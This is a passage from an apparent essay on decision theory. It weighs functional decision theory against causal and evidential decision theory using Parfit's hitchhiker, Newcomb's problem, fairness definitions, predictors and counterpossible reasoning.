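Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the words "depends on". If they refer to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT, and EDT's supporters will say this is the right standard. If they refer to what would happen if the agent acted differently, supporters of CDT will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the result also depends on what is already in the box. They would say the same of the hitchhiker, whose result also depends on a judgement the driver made hours ago. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in the long run in many fair problems, though not in all. But he calls it "tailored to FDT", and he knows of no independent standard by which FDT always does better.

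MacAskill says that arguing from a class of problems one can't define is weak, and that claiming victory in the standard cases begs the question. Supporters of CDT think that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, and they would say the same about refusing to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares use a very similar argument against CDT's supporters, who often appeal to dominance, the principle that one shouldn't choose an act if another is sometimes better and never worse. Refusing dominates paying if one holds the rescue fixed, but paying does better if one lets the driver's judgement vary with the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance can't decide between theories, because each has its own version of it. They think utility can, but the theories also disagree about how to calculate expected utility.

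Demski replies in the comments that the situation isn't symmetrical. CDT and EDT each do best by their own standard, but in many of these problems an agent applying that standard would choose FDT for later decisions, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that a CDT traveller is wrong to refuse to pay once she is in town. She can hold, as Parfit did, that a useful disposition may produce irrational acts.

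### Laws against FDT

The June 2026 attack, which calls FDT "not even wrong", extends the charge. Its author points out that people who hang around academic philosophers will be thought silly if they adopt FDT. He also imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and a predictor much like the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. He says such cases may look unfair, but that Newcomb's problem also makes people's winnings depend on their views about a decision problem.

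A commenter replied that one can invent a world like this for any theory by having a powerful being murder its followers. That is why people call such problems unfair, and FDT wins in fair ones like Parfit's hitchhiker. Another defender of FDT had already had a similar exchange with Schwarz, who had described an environment that punishes FDT. The defender asked what would happen if someone punished CDT instead, and Schwarz answered that this happens in Newcomb's problem. The defender replied that Newcomb's problem punishes people who take two boxes, which is CDT's own choice.

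The defenders are right that the cases differ. Under a law against believing in FDT, a believer suffers whatever she does, whereas in the desert anyone who will pay gets a ride, including someone who rejects FDT. If a law instead fined people for paying drivers, a follower of FDT would add the fine to the cost of the ride. But the torture example still counts against the argument about the beloved daughter, because a parent cares about everything that happens to her daughter, fair or not. To set that example aside, the defenders must restrict the argument to fair problems, so they need to define fairness.

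### When the world contains a copy of an FDT agent

Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that their definition of a fair problem has a difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT might win. The punishment depends only on what each agent does, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

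In a similar case from the comments on Schwarz's post, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back, which she has no way to enforce. She chose the amount after working out whether FDT requires Fred to return the $9. If it didn't, she would have given him only $10. Fred returns the $9 if he follows FDT, because $11 is better than $10, but keeps all $20 if he follows CDT. The reader who suggested the case argues that Alice is fair by any normal definition, because what she does doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows.

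One can change the hitchhiker case in the same way. One driver might assume that everybody follows FDT and correctly work out what an FDT traveller would do. An FDT traveller pays, since otherwise the driver would have left her behind. A CDT traveller gets the same ride and keeps her $1,000, so she does better even though the driver treats everyone alike. A second driver, who assumes that everybody follows CDT, rescues nobody. If each traveller meets the driver who assumes her theory, as the footnote suggests, the FDT traveller loses $1,000 and the CDT traveller loses $1,000,000. If both travellers meet the same driver, the CDT traveller does better with the first driver and equally well with the second.

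Parfit's driver avoids this difficulty because she judges the person in front of her, but Schwarz's main example, Procreation, does not. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So, Schwarz says, FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a much worse life than someone who follows CDT.

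Whether FDT recommends having children depends on the numbers. Let never existing be worth 0, life with children 80 and life without them 100. Let *r* be the probability that the father's choice depended on the same function as the son's, and assume that the father would have had him anyway if it didn't. Having children is then worth 80 and having none is worth 100(1 − *r*), so FDT recommends having children only if *r* is above 20%, which Schwarz can stipulate.

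Defenders have tried several replies:

- The comparison is unequal, because a man who follows CDT gets the benefit of a father who followed FDT. If each man's father followed the same theory as his son, the FDT follower would be miserable and the CDT follower would probably not exist.
- The story is impossible, because the father's own existence would have to depend on his choice in the same way, and so would the grandfather's. Schwarz answers that the man only has reason to believe his father faced the same choice.
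- Procreation is simply unfair to FDT. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a late round in a long online argument, quotes this reply and answers that people who follow CDT in such cases "objectively do better".

The first reply is the strongest, but it changes the problem. In Schwarz's version the father follows FDT whatever the son does, just as the driver in the altered hitchhiker case thinks about FDT whoever the traveller is. Procreation therefore shows that FDT agents can do worse than CDT agents in a problem where nobody is trying to punish them for following FDT, but it doesn't show that payers do worse in Parfit's desert, where the driver's judgement depends on the individual traveller.

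### Attempts at a definition

Work in mathematical logic has made the footnote's difficulty more precise. It defines a problem as fair if any two agents who act the same way get the same outcome. For any decision theory, there is a fair problem whose rules compute what that theory would do and give the best prize for doing something else. A very simple rival theory wins that prize. Choosing at random helps a little, but a problem with more options can reward whichever act the theory is least likely to choose. So under this definition no theory, including FDT, can do at least as well as all its rivals in every fair problem.

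UDT does have a weaker guarantee. For every problem that is provably fair in this sense, there is a finite list of true axioms that would let a version of UDT get the best available outcome. The list can just state which outcome each act leads to. This suggests that UDT fails in such problems because it can't derive the outcomes of its acts, not because it chooses badly given those outcomes. But the axioms vary from problem to problem, so no single version does best in all of them.

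A different proposal also requires the other agents in a problem to be fair. This is meant to exclude a predictor who rewards people for endorsing taking one box, whatever they go on to take, and indirect favouritism, such as a driver who helps only people who would cooperate with someone who helps only the blue-eyed. But the definition refers to itself, because it explains fair agents partly in terms of other fair agents. Its proposer admits that it also puts too few limits on the probabilities agents may use, so one could hide a preference for blue eyes in them.

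Demski thinks Yudkowsky and Soares could have avoided much of this trouble. In the comments on MacAskill's critique, he says that they "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which fairness has an exact meaning. He suggests the single-player extensive-form game, a tree of choices and chance events in which the player may not always know where she is. Every branch ends in a payoff, and only her moves and chance determine which payoff she gets. The tree can't record which decision theory she follows, so it can't represent a problem that punishes her for following FDT. As before, the best policy is the one that does best from the root.

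One can draw the hitchhiker case this way by putting the driver's forecast in the tree as an earlier move by the passenger. She can't tell this move from the real one in town, so her policy must give the same answer at both points. A chance event then makes the driver misread 1% of answers. The two policies have the same values as before, so paying is best, and reaching this result doesn't require a definition of a fair problem.

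Given the tree, this follows by arithmetic, and a supporter of CDT can accept it. But the tree relies on two disputed assumptions. One is that we should judge the passenger's policy from the desert, although she is choosing in town. Demski defends this by arguing that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite way of getting agents into the situation, and that we should judge agents by how they do across the whole construction. Someone who thinks that only the passenger's present options matter will reject that requirement.

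The tree also treats the driver's forecast and the passenger's payment as two instances of a single choice. If the driver based the forecast on something else, such as the passenger's nationality, it would be a chance event and refusing to pay would be the better policy. Similarly, when the world contains a copy of an FDT agent, someone has to decide whether the copy's move belongs to the player. Demski says that the model doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. So the model can be used to find the best policy once one knows which events depend on the passenger's choice, but not to work out which events those are.

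## Does the driver's prediction depend on the choice, and is the case coherent?

Demski's tree yields the best policy only after someone has decided which events depend on the passenger's choice. With a driver who reads faces, the dependence that FDT needs runs through four things:

1. The passenger's decision function returns "pay" or "refuse" for the input "I am in town".
2. In the desert, she forecasts which of these it will return.
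3. Her forecast shows in her face when she promises to pay.
4. The driver reads her face and decides whether to take her.

The hitchhiker's forecast of whether she will pay affects her face, and her face affects the driver. A supporter of CDT accepts both of these causal links. But the payment comes hours after the forecast and can't cause it. FDT connects the two by treating the forecast as an earlier calculation of the same function that produces her decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a journal paper on FDT, describes such calculations as agreeing "for logical rather than causal reasons". The driver doesn't have to calculate anything herself. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe who writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. Her note still depends on the sum, because she would write something else if the answer were different.

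If the passenger forecasts her choice without considering what she would conclude at the cash machine, the driver's prediction does not logically depend on that choice. Suppose she thinks of herself as a decent person and feels sure she will pay. Her face would then look the same whatever her decision function returned, so under FDT she should refuse to pay once she is in town. Yudkowsky's driver guards against this by asking the passenger whether she has really thought it through.

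A forecast that is merely unreliable is less of a problem. If the passenger forecasts correctly 90% of the time, and the driver independently reads the forecast correctly 99% of the time, the driver correctly predicts what the passenger will do about 89% of the time. Paying is the better policy as long as that figure is above about 50%.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends a different account of the connection. The post assumes that the predictor simulates the agent, and argues that she can't know whether she is the simulation, since knowing would change her reasoning and break the dependence. That doesn't fit Parfit's desert, where the passenger knows whether she is forecasting or deciding. A commenter asks what happens if the predictor analyses the agent's brain without simulating it, and others reply that FDT doesn't require the agent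 to wonder whether she is simulated. They are right about the hitchhiker. But the post takes subjunctive dependence for granted, so it doesn't answer critics who doubt that such dependence exists.

### Two drivers with the same accuracy

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that a predictor needn't run or model the agent's algorithm. The predictor might just check nationality, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take two.

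In the desert, suppose that 99% of Scots pay and 99% of English people refuse. A driver who rescues every Scot and nobody English is right 99% of the time, just like the driver who reads faces. The two policies are worth:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who reads faces | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| Driver who checks nationality, Scottish passenger | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Driver who checks nationality, English passenger | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

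On the natural reading of FDT, the passenger should pay the driver who reads faces but not the one who checks nationality, so the 99% figure doesn't determine what FDT recommends. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people resemble the nationality check, so FDT would usually agree with CDT. He adds that the intuition for taking one box, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

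Several commenters reply that refusing to pay is correct when the driver checks nationality and takes only Scots, because a passenger's willingness to pay then has no effect on whether she gets a ride. This seems right for a selfish passenger. Anyone who still feels that the Scot should pay is probably thinking of gratitude.

The reply is harder to accept if the trait is hidden. Suppose the driver tests for a gene that 99% of payers and 1% of refusers carry, and that passengers can't tell whether they have it. If a passenger in the desert learned that she would pay, that would be excellent evidence that she would be rescued. An updateless version of EDT therefore recommends paying, and the values are the same as for the driver who reads faces. FDT recommends refusing, because paying can't change her genes. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, reaches the matching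 verdict for Newcomb's problem, which is to take both boxes and hope to have the right gene.

The driver's stated accuracy is also odd. If every Scot followed FDT, every Scot would refuse to pay a driver who checks nationality, and she would be wrong about all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the smoking lesion problem, where smoking couldn't correlate with the lesion in a population of EDT agents because none of them would smoke. A driver who relies on nationality can be 99% accurate only if most of her passengers don't reason like an FDT passenger.

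Demski suggests that even a statistical regularity might depend slightly on the agent. Suppose a tenth of Scots reason as the passenger does because they all read the same fairy tale as children. If her function returned "refuse", theirs would too, and the share of Scots who pay would drop from 99% to 89%. A driver relying on that statistic would still stop for Scots, so the passenger should still refuse.

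MacAskill also mentions predictors who know someone's past behavior, and these are harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who goes to the gym because she expects to make the same decision next week in the same situation. By that reasoning, a passenger's record of paying earlier drivers could depend on the function she is using now. But if she paid them because the police were watching, the record depends on a different decision.

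### Sharp cut-offs

MacAskill argues that no natural boundary separates a mere statistical regularity from a prediction, so FDT's recommendation must change abruptly at some arbitrary point. Suppose some physical condition makes people likely to pay and also gets them rescued. Under FDT, the passenger should refuse to pay. Now suppose the condition gets people rescued because a driver looks for it. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend paying in this case because the driver is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter.

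Vaniver answers that FDT doesn't switch, because the condition still doesn't depend on the decision. Suppose a driver leaves behind anyone who blushes. If a gene makes unreliable people blush, the driver is responding to the gene. If people blush because they foresee that they will refuse to pay, the driver is responding to their decision. The driver's sophistication doesn't matter, since a machine that measured skin temperature would do as well.

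MacAskill also gives a series of cases in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice. Vaniver and Demski reply that every theory that picks the best option has switches like this. For example, if the price of one hotel rises slowly, at some point a traveller abruptly prefers another.

A rule from *Pragmatic FDT* weights each supposed dependence by the probability that it is real. We can use it to find the point at which the passenger should switch from not paying to paying. Suppose the driver either reads faces with 99% accuracy or takes everyone. Paying is better by $979,010 with the first kind of driver and worse by $1,000 with the second, so the passenger should pay if the chance that the driver reads faces is above about 0.1%. The two policies are equally good at that threshold, so a tiny change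 in the probability there can change which one she should choose but hardly affects how well she can expect to do. This answers MacAskill's objection when the passenger is unsure whether the driver's judgement depends on her. It doesn't help her if she knows everything about a process that only partly resembles her reasoning, because FDT has no agreed measure of partial dependence.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the advice can switch more than once. In Newcomb's problem, an agent should take both boxes if the predictor uses nationality, one box if the predictor runs a good simulation of the agent, and both again if the agent can reliably tell that she isn't the simulation. A passenger can't exploit a similar difference against a driver who reads faces, because the passenger would foresee that she was going to refuse to pay, and her face would show it.

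The post also says that an agent facing a shrewd human judge should usually take both boxes, because gut instinct is limited. That advice doesn't apply to Parfit's hitchhiker, where paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance.

### Two calculators

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two run different algorithms if the foreign minus sign means "negative", and the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive", but the physical facts are the same either way. By this argument, whether the passenger's forecast and her later decision compute the same function depends on how someone chooses to interpret activity in her brain.

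A commenter replies that it doesn't matter which notation is used as long as one can translate between the two. *Pragmatic FDT* formalizes this by defining two functions *f* and *g* as equivalent if some reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs gives *g* = φ∘*f*∘φ⁻¹. The calculators are equivalent under this definition, with a φ that leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of the outputs.

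But relabelling is so permissive that it may allow too many matches. MacAskill imagines that some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's algorithm, so under FDT she must suppose that the economy changes along with her choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

*Pragmatic FDT* tries to exclude such matches with a procedure. The agent finds what CDT recommends, looks for processes that match her own, estimates what she could gain from each match, and departs from CDT only if a match would give her a better result. She must be able to test a match, for instance with randomized trials. Nobody has proposed a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy.

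This works well for the two drivers. If an experimenter randomly assigned travellers to be payers or refusers, the driver who reads faces would still rescue mostly payers, while the driver who checks nationality would rescue the same share of each group. The experiment distinguishes the drivers without settling what an algorithm is, but supporters of CDT can accept its result too. The procedure also has to compare policies from the passenger's position in the desert. If she starts it in town, she gets $0 under CDT and no match can improve on that, so she refuses to pay.

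Some defenders say the prediction's dependence on the choice is part of the agent's model of the world rather than a physical fact. Demski points out that a decision theorist who uses probabilities already relies on something subjective. This makes it a much weaker objection to call the dependence "indeterminate", but FDT would then give strange advice to a passenger with a strange model, and it has no established method for correcting her model.

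### Supposing the impossible

Suppose the passenger's function returns "pay". It does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate refusing, she has to suppose that it returns "refuse". This is a counterpossible, a supposition that something logically or mathematically impossible is true. Schwarz raises three difficulties:

- **Anything follows.** When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they accept whatever they can derive from the false assumption. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the function returned "refuse", the driver would leave the passenger behind, and she would also rescue her.
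- **The probabilities may be incoherent.** The passenger must remain certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes this. But arithmetic may entail that her function returns "pay", so she would be certain of the premises and certain that the conclusion is false. No ordinary probability function allows this.
- **It isn't clear what else changes.** If her function told her to refuse this driver, would it also tell her to break other promises? If so, FDT might recommend paying the driver because of benefits that come from a different decision.

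The second difficulty concerns the −$990,000 expected value of refusing. If the passenger in fact pays, that value is calculated under an impossible supposition. MacAskill adds that if he imagines arithmetic being different, he imagines a world with radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, which doesn't help in deciding whether to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the first difficulty by not deriving anything from the false supposition. Their agent applies Pearl's "do" operator to a graph of what depends on what. Given a graph of the four steps from function to driver, she calculates −$990,000 by ordinary arithmetic. But someone has to supply the graph. Pearl explained how to learn causal connections from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Until someone solves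 it, Schwarz's third difficulty remains as the question of which arrows the graph should have.

They also note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. This comparison helps a passenger who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but it helps less if she already knows that she pays. Demski says that researchers can now assign sensible probabilities to unproved logical claims. So far, though, they have used these probabilities only to build a conditional closer to EDT.

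*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) argues that FDT gives no advice unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. A predictor's algorithm is rarely identical to the agent's, so applying FDT requires knowing what the predictor's algorithm would output if the agent's algorithm gave an output it mathematically cannot give. The paper holds that there is no fact about this.

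He considers the obvious repair of asking what the agent would expect if she learned that her algorithm returned a given answer. But that is updateless EDT, under which the passenger should pay the driver who tests for a gene. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because a machine that tests for the gene runs an algorithm too.

This objection to FDT as a general theory is serious, but the hitchhiker is one of FDT's easier cases. The driver doesn't need an algorithm like the passenger's, because she reads the result of the passenger's own forecast. That forecast is about what the passenger's decision function will return, and it is mistaken if the function returns something else.

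The agent can also avoid the impossible supposition here. Schwarz asks why she shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is false of an agent who pays but still possible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They say she would still have to imagine predictors of her actual function responding as if it had behaved differently. That isn't obviously true in the desert. If the passenger had been a refuser when she met the driver, she would have foreseen refusing, and the driver would have seen it in her face, without any change to arithmetic. This supports paying as a policy, but the passenger still needs a reason to follow that policy once she is in town.

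### Does CDT need impossible suppositions too?

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, an agent can take only one act, so a CDT agent who considers the alternatives also imagines something impossible. They say she imagines her body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336.

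Schwarz questions whether CDT relies on impossible suppositions. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, he thinks, she imagines a situation in which her decision function returns "take one box". He says the versions of CDT by David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't use impossible suppositions. The passenger at the cash machine can likewise imagine someone in her position who decides to walk away. That person may use a different function or may have made a mistake, and both are possible. FDT in its original form can't avoid impossible suppositions this way, because it changes what the function itself returns.

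In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski also argued that CDT shares the problem because physics is mathematics, so suppositions about physical events are ultimately suppositions about mathematics. A commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. The change may break a physical law, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed and said he no longer endorsed the argument. He had separately argued that any theory must deal with agents who can prove what they will do. That is a problem for idealized agents of every kind, but it doesn't show that an ordinary passenger must suppose something impossible to follow CDT.

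### A driver who never errs

A perfect driver creates a different difficulty. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong points out that such a driver never gives a lift to someone who always refuses to pay. Asking what he would do in town therefore assumes a contradiction, from which any answer follows. The driver has the same problem, because she must answer this question before deciding whether to stop.

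One repair is to give the driver a small error rate. Leong imagines a random number from 1 to 10,000. The driver takes everyone if the number is 1 and judges perfectly otherwise. Even if the number is 120, one can ask what the refuser would have done in town had it been 1. With a fare of $1,000, paying then has an expected value of −$1,000 and refusing −$999,900, so the advice is to pay. But this changes the problem, and Leong notes that people may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

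Leong's other repair keeps the driver perfect but redefines what the driver predicts. A refuser can't be in town, so the driver instead predicts, always correctly, what the refuser's decision algorithm would return if given the observations a payer would have there. If it would return "refuse", that counts as what he would have done in town, and the driver leaves him behind. Leong later noticed that UDT already works in much this way, because its policies specify a response even to observations the agent could never make.

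The usual version of Parfit's hitchhiker avoids this contradiction, because a driver who is 99% accurate still takes one in a hundred of the people who would refuse to pay to town. The problem with counterpossibles remains, because a given function's output is fixed no matter how often the driver errs.

The error rate also affects the argument that refusers do better in town. A commenter on Schwarz's post claims that the cases in which CDT beats FDT are mostly impossible. A refuser in town would be impossible if the driver were perfect. Schwarz answers that he always meant predictors who can make mistakes.

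### How the passenger got there

Demski's requirement that a decision problem come with a "construction" applies to all of these cases. Besides saying that a passenger is in town and that her driver is 99% accurate, one must say how travellers meet drivers, what the drivers look at and whom they take. If the driver is perfect, no construction is possible for a refuser at the cash machine, because no sequence of events puts her there.

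Demski thinks such a breakdown can be a good sign, because it means an agent's way of deciding has made a bad situation impossible. He cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). A correspondent quoted there agrees that problems with strong predictors need fuller descriptions, but guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer without a new decision theory.

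*Pragmatic FDT* also uses game theory, treating the driver as another player who responds to what the passenger would do in a situation that may never arise. A full description of this game settles how often each kind of passenger is rescued and what each policy is worth, but not whether a passenger should keep to the best policy once paying no longer benefits her. The paper describes that question as one of game theory's oldest disputes.
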